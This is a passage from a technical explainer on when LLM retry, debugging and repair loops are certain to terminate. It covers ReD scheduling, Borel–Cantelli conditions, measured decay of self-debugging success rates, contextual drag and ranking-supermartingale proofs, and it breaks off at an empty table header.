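ReD's advantage is greater when the expected wait is infinite. For a very large pool with an exponent α below 1, Meir and colleagues prove that the number of tasks solved by solve-to-completion grows only like t^α, where t is the total number of attempts. With α = ½, a hundred times as many attempts solve ten times as many tasks. Under ReD, the number of solved tasks grows in proportion to t as long as new tasks are available.

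They also prove that if the scaffold has no information about a task's difficulty except its past failures, no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks on average at any budget. Each failure lowers the expected value of p for that task, as in the Beta formula, so the best choice is always the task with the fewest failures, which is the one at the front of ReD's queue. A scaffold with other information about difficulty might do better.

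Meir and colleagues measured the gains by storing the outcomes of repeated attempts and replaying them in random order under both methods. With an average budget of one attempt per problem, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K under ReD and 34% under solve-to-completion. With three times that budget, it solved 99.0% and 98.3%, respectively.

The gains were larger on SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a full run of a coding agent. Using the runs that Brown and colleagues had released for 266 of the issues, they compared the attempts needed to reach a given coverage:

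| Issues solved | Solve-to-completion | ReD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 35 |
| 10% | 6,448 | 182 | 36 |
| 20% | 13,044 | 536 | 24 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18 |

The cost savings were similar, between 18-fold and 38-fold, but solve-to-completion is a weak baseline because few engineers would let an agent make hundreds of attempts at one issue while others wait. Meir and colleagues also tested versions that make several attempts at a task before moving on. With an average budget of five attempts per HumanEval problem, Llama 3.1 8B solved 88.2% of the problems with one attempt per visit, 87.3% with two, 83.6% with four and 52.2% with eight. Most of the benefit at that budget comes from moving on reasonably soon. The choice matters much more with an average budget of one attempt per problem, where the model solved 63.9% with one attempt per visit and 36.4% with two.

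ReD changes the order of the attempts but not the number that each task needs. In the example with 1,000 tasks, both methods take about 5,600 attempts on average to solve every task. Meir and colleagues say that ReD makes a divergent expected wait finite, referring to the time until the scaffold solves *some* task from an unlimited pool. The expected number of attempts on a randomly chosen task is still infinite if it was infinite before, and a user with a single task gains nothing.

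The order matters when some tasks are impossible. Solve-to-completion never gets past the first task with p = 0. If one task in a pool of 100 is impossible and the order is random, it solves 49.5 of the other 99 on average, however large the budget. ReD solves all 99 with probability one, because every unsolved task keeps getting new attempts. After that it retries the impossible task forever, so the program still needs a limit to terminate.

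A ReD run also provides an estimate of the exponent at no extra cost. Let R_n be the number of unsolved tasks after n rounds. If p has a Beta distribution, then on average

R_n / (R_n − R_{n+1}) = n/α + (α + β)/α,

so plotting the left side against n gives a line with slope 1/α. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Meir and colleagues obtained α = 0.34 from the first 15 rounds, the same value as from a direct fit to 100 attempts per problem. A slope above 1 warns an engineer that the average cost of finishing every task may be far higher than the early rounds suggest.

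## Debugging loops whose chance of success falls with each attempt

A debugging loop runs the model's code, adds the failed code and the error message to the prompt, and asks for a correction. The chance of success on a single task can therefore change from one attempt to the next. Earlier failures may help the model by ruling out mistakes, or hinder it by giving it wrong code to imitate. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that some practitioners keep failed actions in the context so that the model won't repeat them, while others clear old results to save space.

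If each failure makes the next attempt a little less likely to pass, the chance of passing may have no positive lower bound across attempts. If the chance falls fast enough, the loop has a positive probability of running forever, even though every attempt has some chance of passing.

### How fast the chance can fall

Let p_n again be the chance that attempt n passes, given that all earlier attempts failed. By the chain rule of probability,

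P(T > n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Let p_n be the probability that attempt n succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed. If every p_n is below 1, the loop stops almost surely if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite, whether or not the attempts are independent.

If the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite, the loop stops with probability 1. Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x), P(T > n) is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_n)), which goes to zero as n grows. If the sum is finite, the loop has a positive probability of never stopping. In that case we can choose N so that the terms after p_N add up to less than ½. A run that has failed N times passes at some later attempt with probability at most the sum of those terms, so at least half of such runs never stop. P(T > N) is also positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

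Three sequences show what can happen:

| p_n | First attempt passes | Fifth attempt passes | Unfinished after 10 | Unfinished after 1,000 | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−n | 50% | 3.1% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 25% | 2.8% | 54.5% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1/(n + 1) | 50% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

If the chance of success on attempt n is 2^−n, the product of the failure probabilities has no simple formula, but it converges quickly to about 0.2888. For 1/(n + 1)², each factor equals i(i + 2)/(i + 1)². Most terms cancel, leaving P(T > n) = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which tends to ½. For 1/(n + 1), the factors are ½, ⅔, ¾, …, so P(T > n) = 1/(n + 1). This loop stops with probability 1, but its mean number of attempts is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite.

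A loop can also finish quickly even if its chance of success falls toward zero. If attempt n succeeds with probability p_n = 2/(n + 2), then the probability of needing more than n attempts is P(T > n) = 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the loop takes two attempts on average.

The standard results here are the two *Borel–Cantelli lemmas*, which concern an infinite sequence of events. If the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many happen. To apply the lemmas to a retry loop, suppose the scaffold keeps making independent attempts even after one passes. If the attempts' chances of success have an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many attempts pass, and the loop needs only one. If the sum is finite, then with probability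 one only finitely many pass, possibly none.

The conclusion of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma can fail when attempts are not independent. If a cache returns the same response every time, each attempt has the same overall probability p > 0 of passing, so these probabilities sum to infinity, but the attempts all pass or all fail together. The chain-rule condition handles this case correctly because it uses the probability that each attempt passes given that all earlier ones failed, which is zero for every attempt after the first.

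Paul Lévy's version of the Borel–Cantelli lemmas doesn't require independent events, because it uses the probability of each event given the full history before it. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when these conditional probabilities sum to infinity. A retry loop therefore has probability zero of running forever while its chances of passing, each conditioned on the earlier attempts, sum to infinity.

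Lévy's version is useful when the chance of success falls at different speeds on different runs. Suppose attempt n passes with probability c/n, where c depends on the model's first draft and can be arbitrarily close to zero. No positive sequence is a lower bound for all runs, but the chances on each run sum to infinity, so the loop stops almost surely. If half the runs instead pass attempt n with probability 2^−n and the other half pass each attempt with probability ½, then 14.4% of runs never stop.

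### Measured decay in debugging loops

To see how the chance changes in practice, Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, measured the share of the remaining problems that each attempt solves. If N_i problems are still unsolved before debugging attempt i and the attempt solves S_i of them, the share is

I_i = S_i / N_i.

If a first attempt solves 60 of 100 problems and the second solves 10 more, the second has solved 10 of the 40 remaining problems, or 25%. This share, measured at attempt n, is an estimate of p_n for a randomly chosen problem. The PyCapsule system makes one initial attempt and up to five corrections. With GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the share fell roughly exponentially. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the third correction onwards, but Qwen still solved some problems on the fifth.

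Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, turned this pattern into a way of comparing models. They fit the curve

E(t) = E₀·e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved on the initial attempt, t counts corrections, and λ is the speed of decay. The share falls by half every ln 2/λ corrections. They tested 18 models on HumanEval. The curve fitted 13 of them very well, with an R² of at least 0.9, and three poorly, including GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, too few for a fit.

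If the same curve continued forever, p_n would be E₀·e^(−λ(n−1)), and the sum of all the p_n would be E₀/(1 − e^(−λ)). This is finite for every positive λ, so exponential decay implies that some runs never stop. The last two columns below are calculated from the published E₀ and λ:

| Model | E₀ | λ | Solved in 6 attempts, measured | Solved in 6 attempts, from the curve | Never solved, from the curve |
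|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 1.33 | 82.3% | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 51.2% | 0.93 | 66.5% | 65.9% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 45.7% | 0.47 | 74.4% | 74.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.2% | 0.46 | 94.2% | 94.3% | 5.0% |

The last column extrapolates far beyond the data. Each curve is fitted to at most six points, and the later points are based on few problems. For example, GPT-4 solved 90% of HumanEval on its initial attempt, which left only 16 problems for all its corrections. Before fitting each curve, Adnan and Kuhn also drop attempts that solved no problems. For some models, the λ in their text differs from the one in their table, and the values above come from the table.

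The exponential curve can't hold forever if the model samples from its full distribution. Every HumanEval problem has a correct solution, and bounded logits give that solution a minimum probability in any context, so the sum of the p_n is infinite. But the minimum can be as small as the 10^−3606 calculated earlier, so "never" in the table fairly describes what a user would see.

### Decline or selection

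A falling share of solved problems doesn't show that the model gets worse at any of them. The earlier pool of tasks, where p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and failures don't change the p of any task, has the same P(T > n) as a pool where failures lower the chance of success on every problem as 1/(n + 1). The two pools have the same expected number of passes at every attempt, so no analysis of the pooled counts can distinguish them.

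Selection can also make the success rate decay exponentially. If 20% of problems are impossible and the rest have p = 0.6 on every attempt, successive attempts solve 48%, 37%, 23%, 12%, 6% and 2% of the problems that remain. Each share eventually becomes about 0.4 times the one before, because each attempt leaves 40% of the remaining solvable problems unsolved, along with all the impossible ones.

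PyCapsule keeps only the latest failed solution in the prompt, so errors don't accumulate in the context across corrections. This suggests that selection explains much of the decline in its success rate. Adnan and colleagues themselves suggest that stronger models solve the tractable problems early and leave few for later attempts.

Independent runs are a better guide to how strong selection can be. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs of coding agents on software issues, with repeated runs on many of the issues. They calculated the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The ICC was between 0.71 and 0.82 in their four combinations of model and scaffold. It would be 0.33 if p were uniform between 0 and 1.

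The ICC determines how much the pass rate falls after one failure when the runs are independent. Let p̄ be the average of p. The chance that a second run passes on a task where the first run failed is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, which equals

p₂ = (1 − ICC)·p̄.

The measured correlations therefore imply that the chance of success falls by 71–82% from the first run to the second, even with no errors in the context. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The tasks are different, but selection alone could cause a decline as large as the one they found.

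Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, puts the opposite case in a simple model. The first attempt passes with probability p₀, and every later one passes with a lower probability p₁ because a failed attempt has contaminated the context. (Here p₀ is for the first attempt and p₁ for all the others.) Then

P(T > K) = (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang fits this model to the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of the issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified on one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with p = 0.761 would have solved 98.6%. Yang calculates the model's only free parameter, p₁ = 0.113, from the 81.2% figure, so the model has to reproduce that figure exactly, although Yang presents the close fit as validation.

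A model without contamination fits equally well. If 18.8% of the issues are impossible for Verdent and each attempt on the others passes with probability 0.937, it solves 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang also reports that USEagent, which started each attempt afresh, solved 33.2% of its tasks on one attempt and 49.5% within five. A constant p would give 86.7% within five. Yang attributes this gap to differences in task difficulty, which could equally explain Verdent's smaller gap.

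Yang's loop also stops almost surely despite this kind of contamination, because its chance of success never falls below p₁. It takes 1 + (1 − p₀)/p₁ attempts on average, or 3.1 with the fitted values. A loop has a positive probability of never stopping only if its chance of success falls fast enough that the sum of the chances over all attempts is finite.

### What errors in the context do

A researcher can isolate the effect of earlier errors by giving a model the same problem with and without them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contextual Drag* with 11 models on eight kinds of reasoning task. They chose fairly hard problems that strong open models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed to solve, and used those models' wrong solutions as the errors. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, but the drop varied widely between models. On problems from the 2024 AIME, one wrong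 draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, and GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

Telling the model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new answers also resembled the wrong draft's structure more closely than answers written without the draft did. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy fell with each round, whereas a majority vote over independent answers improved as the number of answers grew.

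A second wrong draft had a less consistent effect. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 16.9% with one wrong draft and 13.2% with two. On the AIME problems above, it rose from 17.5% to 21.3% with the second draft. In both cases, most of the damage came from the first wrong draft. This pattern is closer to Yang's single drop than to steady exponential decay.

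In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested longer histories by repeating a wrong answer up to ten times. One copy reduced the accuracy of three small open models on multiple-choice tests by 10–42%, and five copies reduced it by 24–62%. For Gemma-2-9B on GPQA, 70% of the model's wrong answers matched the repeated one after two copies, 90% after five and 99% after ten. With ten copies, the model's 50 answers to each question were all the same. This is strong evidence that repeated errors can keep lowering the chance of success. The effect is probably smaller in a debugging loop, where failures differ from each other and come with error messages.

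Models that reason at length before answering may resist this effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the earlier totals. As the share of planted errors rose, models without extended reasoning, even the larger ones, made more mistakes at turn 100, while models with extended reasoning were largely unaffected. Cheng and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since all their models reasoned at length, but the wrong drafts in their study contained whole arguments that a model could copy, not just wrong totals.

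Information about earlier failures can also raise the chance of success. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), a separate "debug consultant" gave two machine-learning agents the lessons from previous errors. For one of them, AIDE, the share of bugs that repeated an earlier one fell from 46% to 7.8%, and the share of runs with a valid submission rose from 81% to 100%. The effect of such information seems to depend heavily on whether the scaffold passes on a lesson or the failed attempt itself.

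### An experiment that separates the two explanations

The pooled counts can't distinguish decline from selection, but a randomised experiment can. Run the ordinary loop until k attempts have failed, then assign the unsolved tasks at random to two groups. In one group, the scaffold continues with the full history. In the other, it clears the history and restores the original files. Let c be the share of tasks that pass on the next attempt in the group that continues, f the share in the group that starts afresh, and p₁ the share that passed on the very first attempt. Then

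c/p₁ = (f/p₁)·(c/f).

The factor f/p₁ measures selection, because both shares come from a clean context and only the mix of tasks differs. The factor c/f measures the effect of the context, because the two groups contain similar tasks.

If each of the two pools that gave the same curve, 1/(n + 1), starts with 1,000 tasks, about 100 are left in each pool after nine failures. The experimenter retries 50 of these with the old context and 50 with a clean one. If p is constant on each task, about 4.5 tasks pass in each group. If the history causes the whole decline, about 4.5 pass with the old context and 25 with a clean one. To find out whether the loop stops, the experimenter must also repeat the test at several values of k, since a context effect that levels off keeps the chance of success above a positive minimum.

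Adnan and Kuhn came fairly close to this experiment. With the same limit of six attempts, they compared continuous debugging with a version that cleared the conversation once the fitted curve had fallen by 50% or 80%. With the earlier restart, the share of problems Llama 3.1 8B solved rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, a gain of 16 problems out of 164. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 84.1% to 92.1%. Across nine models and two restart points, 16 of the 18 results improved. Selection alone would produce no difference, so the context probably did lower the chance of success for several of these models. But some of the changes amount to a single problem, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much of the change is noise.

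A coding test by Nam and colleagues also resembles a debugging loop. For each of three commercial models, they took 50 programming problems that the model had failed on its first try and had it try again, either with a clean context or after five turns containing a wrong solution. The wrong solutions reduced accuracy by 36% on average. However, the model received no test results, so it couldn't benefit from the feedback a debugging loop provides.

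Results from newer agents are more mixed. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) made 20 attempts in each condition and had one success without a fresh context and none with one, which is too little data to settle anything. In *PAUSE* (2026), which went back to 223 failed attempts by a coding agent, a better plan made far more difference than a clean history. Continuing from a saved point recovered 9 of the attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol supplied a new plan, continuing recovered 79 and restarting with that plan recovered 81, although restarting took twice as many model calls.

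There is therefore good evidence that wrong answers in the context can reduce p, especially for smaller models, and that selection accounts for much of the decay in pooled results. None of these experiments shows a chance of success that keeps falling over hundreds of attempts, as it would have to in a real loop for the sum of the chances to be finite.

### Restarts restore a floor

A scaffold can guarantee termination without settling this question. Suppose that it clears everything after every m failed attempts, and that the first attempt from a clean start passes with probability p₁ > 0. Every block of m attempts then begins with a fresh chance of p₁, whatever happened in earlier blocks, so

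P(T > n) ≤ (1 − p₁)^⌊n/m⌋,

where ⌊n/m⌋ is the number of complete blocks in n attempts. The bound goes to zero, and the expected number of attempts is at most m/p₁. The uniform floor now applies to blocks instead of single attempts. Inside a block, the chance of success may fall as fast as it likes.

The exact mean is easy to calculate. Let r be the chance that a block passes, and let P(T > i) refer to the loop without restarts. A block takes P(T > 0) + … + P(T > m − 1) attempts on average, and the loop needs 1/r blocks on average, so

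E[T] = (P(T > 0) + … + P(T > m − 1)) / r.

Suppose attempt n succeeds with probability p_n = 2^−n. Without restarts, 28.9% of runs never stop. With a restart after every attempt (m = 1), the loop takes 2 attempts on average. Setting m = 1 is always best if the chance of success falls from the first failure.

Feedback often helps at first, which favours a longer block of attempts between restarts. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 on the first attempt, 0.5 after the first error message, and 0.05 on every later attempt. The loop takes 8.7 attempts on average without restarts, 3.3 with a restart after every attempt, 2.6 with a restart after every two, and 3.1 with a restart after every three. An engineer who doesn't know the best block length can use the schedule that Luby and colleagues devised for randomised algorithms, which has blocks of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its expected time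 exceeds the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor.

*Blueprint2Code* uses a similar rule. After five failed repairs, it abandons the current plan and starts again with the next-best one. The theorem applies here only if the plans never run out, or if the scaffold eventually returns to a plan with a positive chance of success.

The restart must also clear whatever caused the failure. If the agent has deleted a necessary file, a new conversation in the same folder may still have p = 0. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied failed runs of coding agents and found that, after an unrecoverable error, 18% stopped soon afterwards and 82% kept working without making progress. Restoring the original files as well as the prompt would give such runs a new chance.

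Restarts can't help with selection, because a restart leaves a fixed p unchanged and a mean that is infinite over all tasks stays infinite. Clearing the context also discards useful work. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and compared uninterrupted runs with ones that their rules stopped partway and restarted. Uninterrupted runs solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 settings. The comparison covers restarts in the middle of an attempt, before the checker has rejected anything, but it shows that restarting to guarantee eventual success can reduce the number of tasks solved within a budget.

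### When a single output ends

A single model call is also a loop, in which each new token is an attempt to end the text. Let p_n now be the chance that token n is the end marker, given that the text hasn't ended before. By the same theorem, if every p_n is below 1, the output ends with probability one if and only if the p_n sum to infinity. Du and colleagues prove this in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, where "tight" means that endless texts have total probability zero. They also give a condition that is easier to check. The model is tight if the chance that token n ends the text is at least f(n), whatever the earlier tokens are, and the f(n) sum to infinity.

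A model's logits can make it fail this test. Suppose the vocabulary has one ordinary token and the end marker, and the ordinary token's logit exceeds the end marker's by n at step n. Then p_n = 1/(1 + eⁿ), the sum of the p_n is finite, and about 60% of outputs never end. If the gap is only ln n, then p_n = 1/(1 + n), which is the third sequence in the table above. The output then ends with probability one, but its average length is infinite.

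In a transformer, the internal values stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, so the gap between logits is bounded too. The probability of the end marker therefore never falls below a fixed positive minimum, unless truncated decoding removes the marker. With the earlier figures of a logit gap of at most 30 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that minimum is about 10^−18, which guarantees only that the average output is no longer than about 10^18 tokens. A length limit gives a useful bound. If the scaffold discards the unfinished text and restarts from the original prompt, each new call has the same positive chance of ending within the limit with an accepted answer, provided such an answer is possible.

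## A repair loop that can break what it fixes: proof by ranking supermartingale

A debugging loop seldom fixes a broken program in a single step. A repair may fix one failing test and leave the others, or break a test that used to pass. *TensorBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a compiler-based framework, reports that 16.1% to 36.7% of their patches broke at least one existing test, depending on the agent. A loop whose repairs can break passing tests needs a different proof from one whose attempts simply pass or fail.

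Suppose that x tests fail. Each repair fixes one of them with probability p, breaks a passing test with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x − 1    with probability p
    x := x + 1    with probability q
    otherwise leave x unchanged
```

Here p is the chance of fixing one test, not of passing the whole suite, and T counts repairs. We first assume x has no upper limit. The uniform floor doesn't apply to this loop. When ten tests are failing, one repair can't fix them all, so the chance of stopping on that repair is zero.

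### Progress on average

The usual proof that an ordinary program terminates uses a *ranking function*, a whole number that falls on every pass and can't drop below zero. The number of failing tests, x, isn't a ranking function because it sometimes rises. But if p is greater than q, each repair lowers x by p − q on average.

A sequence of random values V₀, V₁, V₂, … is a *martingale* if the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the current value. It is a *supermartingale* if the expected next value is at most the current value. A *ranking supermartingale* never drops below zero, and for some fixed ε > 0 it satisfies

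E[V_{n+1} | history] ≤ V_n − ε

as long as the loop is running. For the repair loop with p > q, V = x is a ranking supermartingale with ε = p − q.

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, proved that a program with a ranking supermartingale terminates almost surely. Their programs have random choices but no demonic ones. Fioriti and Hermanns extended the theorem to demonic choice in *Probabilistic Termination* (2015), which shares its title with Kaminski's chapter. They also proved a bound on the expected time:

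E[T] ≤ V₀/ε.

The measure can take fractional values and combine several variables. In one of Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's examples, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves one unit per step. The hare jumps with probability ½, by a random distance between 0 and 10, and the loop stops when the hare is in front. The hare moves 2.5 units per step on average, so the tortoise's lead shrinks by an average of 1.5. The hare can finish up to 9 units ahead, so the measure is the lead plus 9, which never drops below zero. It starts at 39, so the race takes at most 39/1.5 = 26 steps on average.

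### Why the bound holds

Let V_n be the measure after n repairs, and let it keep its last value once the loop has stopped. The measure falls by ε on average in runs that are still going and stays the same in the others, so

E[V_{n+1}] ≤ E[V_n] − ε·P(T > n).

Applying this for n = 0, 1, …, N − 1 gives

0 ≤ E[V_N] ≤ V₀ − ε·(P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > N − 1)).

The sum in brackets therefore can't exceed V₀/ε for any N. As N grows, the sum tends to E[T], so E[T] ≤ V₀/ε. Since E[T] is finite, the loop terminates almost surely.

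Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan prove termination differently, without a time bound. They add the expected progress back to V_n. The resulting sequence, V_n + εn, is still a supermartingale and is bounded below, so it converges with probability one. If a run never stopped, V_n would have to fall like −εn and eventually drop below its lower bound, which is impossible.

For the repair loop, the theorem gives

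E[T] ≤ x/(p − q).

With p = 0.5, q = 0.3 and ten failing tests, the bound is 10/0.2 = 50 repairs, which is also the exact mean. Let m be the expected number of repairs needed to bring x down by one. Then m = 1 + (1 − p − q)·m + q·2m, because a breakage leaves two tests to fix instead of one. Since m is finite by the theorem, m = 1/(p − q), which is 5 here.

Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 31 repairs. From the mean alone, we can conclude only that at most 1% of runs need more than 5,000. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan use a sharper tool, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale with bounded steps can stray from its starting value. In this example, x + 0.2n is a martingale until the loop stops, and no step changes it by more than 1.2. If the loop is still running after n repairs, x is at least 1, so the martingale has risen by at least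 0.2n − 9. For n above 45, the inequality gives

P(T > n) ≤ exp(−(0.2n − 9)² / (2.88n)),

which drops below 1% at n = 417.

In the proof, p and q may depend on x, on the history or on an opponent's choices, as long as x falls by at least ε on average at every repair. A repair may also break several tests at once. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose change passed the tests for its own task and the next one, but left undefined names that made 8 of 10 tests fail at a later task. If a repair fixes one test with probability 0.5 and breaks eight with probability 0.05, x still falls by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average, so clearing ten failures takes 100 repairs on average.

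### When fixes and breakages balance

If p = q, x neither rises nor falls on average. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan note that their method can't handle this case, even though the loop terminates almost surely. No other choice of V would help, because a ranking supermartingale would imply that the expected number of iterations is finite, and here it is infinite.

But the expected time is infinite, as it was for the random walk with a fair coin, which is this loop with p = q = ½. Fioriti and Hermanns prove more generally that the expected time is infinite if a non-negative measure reaches zero only when the loop stops, never falls on average, and changes by a bounded amount on average at each step.

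The proof rule that McIver and colleagues published in 2018 covers the balanced loop. It has four premises about a non-negative measure V:

1. *Some fact about the variables holds at the start and after every pass.* For the repair loop, the fact is that x is a whole number and not negative. If x could start at 2.5, a fix could take it from 0.5 to −0.5, and V = x would no longer be non-negative.

2. *V is positive as long as the loop is running.* With V = x this is immediate.

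3. *V makes progress.* From a state with V = v, one pass lowers V by at least d(v) with probability at least c(v). Both functions must be positive for every v > 0, and neither may increase as v grows. For the repair loop, d = 1 and c = p.

4. *V is a supermartingale.* When p = q, the expected next value of x is exactly x.

If all four conditions hold, the loop terminates almost surely. V may be unbounded above, and its average decrease may be zero, so the rule goes beyond both McIver and Morgan's bounded measure and the ranking supermartingale.

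The third premise restricts d and c because positive progress on every pass doesn't guarantee termination. If V starts at 1 and halves on every pass, it always falls but never reaches zero. The rule doesn't apply here because d can't increase with v, so d(1) could be no larger than the fall at any smaller value. Those falls shrink towards zero, so d(1) can't be positive. The fourth premise is also needed because, when p < q, V = x satisfies the other three but the loop can run forever.

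The proof for the repair loop has three steps. We first choose a ceiling H above the starting value of x and follow the loop until x reaches zero or exceeds H. In this range x is bounded and falls with probability p at each repair, so by McIver and Morgan's bounded rule it leaves the range with probability one.

Second, let e be the probability that x leaves at the top. The expected value of x when it leaves, at either end, is at least e·H, and it can't be more than the starting value because x is a supermartingale. So e ≤ x/H, where x is the starting value, and the loop stops with probability at least 1 − x/H.

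Third, this holds for every H. A ceiling of 1,000 shows that at least 99% of runs from ten failing tests finish, and a ceiling of a million shows that at least 99.999% do. No number below one satisfies all these bounds, so the probability of stopping is one. The same proof works for other loops once V is divided by d(H) and rounded up to a whole number, which then falls by at least one.

The rule also allows demonic choice. McIver and colleagues analyse a walk that goes down with probability ½, and otherwise goes up or stays still as an opponent chooses. In the repair loop, p = ½ and the opponent decides whether each unsuccessful repair breaks a test. The expected next value of x is at most x whatever the opponent does, so the loop stops almost surely. An engineer who knows only that q never exceeds p can still prove termination, but not that the mean number of iterations is finite.

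### Using variable progress

The functions c and d also make the rule useful for loops whose chance of success changes. Consider again a debugging loop that passes on attempt n with probability 1/(n + 1). Let V be the number of the current attempt, and let it become zero when an attempt passes. With probability n/(n + 1) the attempt fails and V rises to n + 1, so its expected next value is

(n + 1) · n/(n + 1) = n.

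V is therefore a martingale. It drops by at least 1 with probability 1/(v + 1), which is always positive and shrinks as v grows. The rule gives almost-sure termination without any infinite series.

In another of their examples, which they call the fair-in-the-limit random walk, breakages are always more likely than fixes. Translated into repairs, it has

p = x/(2x + 1) and q = (x + 1)/(2x + 1).

With one failing test, the chance of a fix is ⅓ and the chance of a breakage is ⅔. With 100, the chances are almost equal. The measure x rises on average, so the engineer needs a different measure. McIver and colleagues use V = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/x. A fix lowers V by 1/x, and a breakage raises it by 1/(x + 1). Each change multiplied by its probability equals 1/(2x + 1), so the two cancel on average. Because V also drops by 1/x with probability at least ⅓, the loop terminates almost surely.

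This conclusion has very little practical value. Because V is a martingale, the chance that a run starting from ten failing tests reaches N failures before it reaches zero is exactly

(1 + ½ + … + 1/10) / (1 + ½ + … + 1/N).

These sums grow so slowly that the chance is still 1% when N is about 10^127, so one run in a hundred would break more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe before finishing.

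### More breakages than fixes

Now let p and q be constant with p < q. Let h be the probability that x ever gets one lower than it is now. One repair fixes a test, changes nothing, or breaks a test, in which case x must come down twice:

h = p + (1 − p − q)·h + q·h².

The solutions are 1 and p/q. As in the equation for demonic choice, the smaller solution is the right one, because only runs that stop after finitely many repairs count. To finish from x failing tests, the loop must get one lower x times, so the chance that it ever finishes is

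(p/q)^x.

This is the formula for Morgan's counter, extended to allow repairs that change nothing. Those repairs slow the loop down but don't affect the probability that it finishes. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, a loop that starts with one failing test finishes with probability ⅔.

McIver and colleagues also give a certificate for proving that a loop does *not* terminate almost surely: a non-constant martingale that is bounded above and positive while the loop runs. Here V = 1 − (p/q)^x meets these conditions, because its expected next value equals its current value and it stays between 0 and 1.

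This V narrowly fails the termination rule. Every fix lowers it, but with p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, a fix lowers V by ⅓ when one test fails and by only 0.009 when ten do. The fall tends to zero as V approaches 1, so d would have to be zero from 1 upwards. The rule requires d to be positive for all positive values, including those that V never reaches. The proof needs this because it raises the ceiling H without limit, and raising H above 1 gives no information about a V that stays below 1.

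Whether the loop is certain to finish depends on how many tests a bad repair breaks, as well as how often bad repairs happen. Suppose every repair either fixes one test or breaks two, with equal probability. The equation becomes h = ½ + ½h³, and its smallest positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Starting from ten failing tests, the loop finishes with probability 0.8%. If each bad repair broke only one test, the loop would finish with probability one.

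### A suite of 20 tests

A real test suite has a limited number of tests, so x can't rise forever. Suppose there are 20 tests, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.6 as before. When all 20 fail, a repair that would otherwise have broken a test changes nothing. The loop has 21 states and can reach zero from each of them, so by the rule for finite chains it stops almost surely, in finite expected time.

To find that time, let e_k be the expected number of repairs needed to get from k failing tests to k − 1. From 20 failures, only a fix can change anything, so e₂₀ = 1/0.4 = 2.5. From any smaller k, a breakage forces the loop to get from k + 1 back to k and then to start again:

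e_k = 1 + 0.6·(e_{k+1} + e_k), and so e_k = 2.5 + 1.5·e_{k+1}.

This gives e₁₉ = 6.25 and e₁₈ = 11.875. Each step down multiplies the wait by roughly 1.5. At the bottom,

e₁ = 2.5·(1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹⁹) = 5·(1.5²⁰ − 1) ≈ 16,600.

Starting from one failing test, the loop therefore takes about 16,600 repairs on average. It takes about 49,000 from ten failures and about 49,800 from all 20. The starting point makes little difference once x is fairly large, because the loop tends to drift up to 20 failures anyway.

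The average of 16,600 repairs describes almost no run. About two-thirds of runs that start from one failing test finish before all 20 tests fail, after about five repairs on average. The other third reach 20 failing tests and then need about 50,000 more repairs. Without the limit on x, about a third of runs would never finish.

The next table compares three agents that start with one failing test:

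| p | q | Chance of finishing, x unlimited | Mean repairs, x unlimited | Mean repairs, 20 tests | Mean repairs, 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
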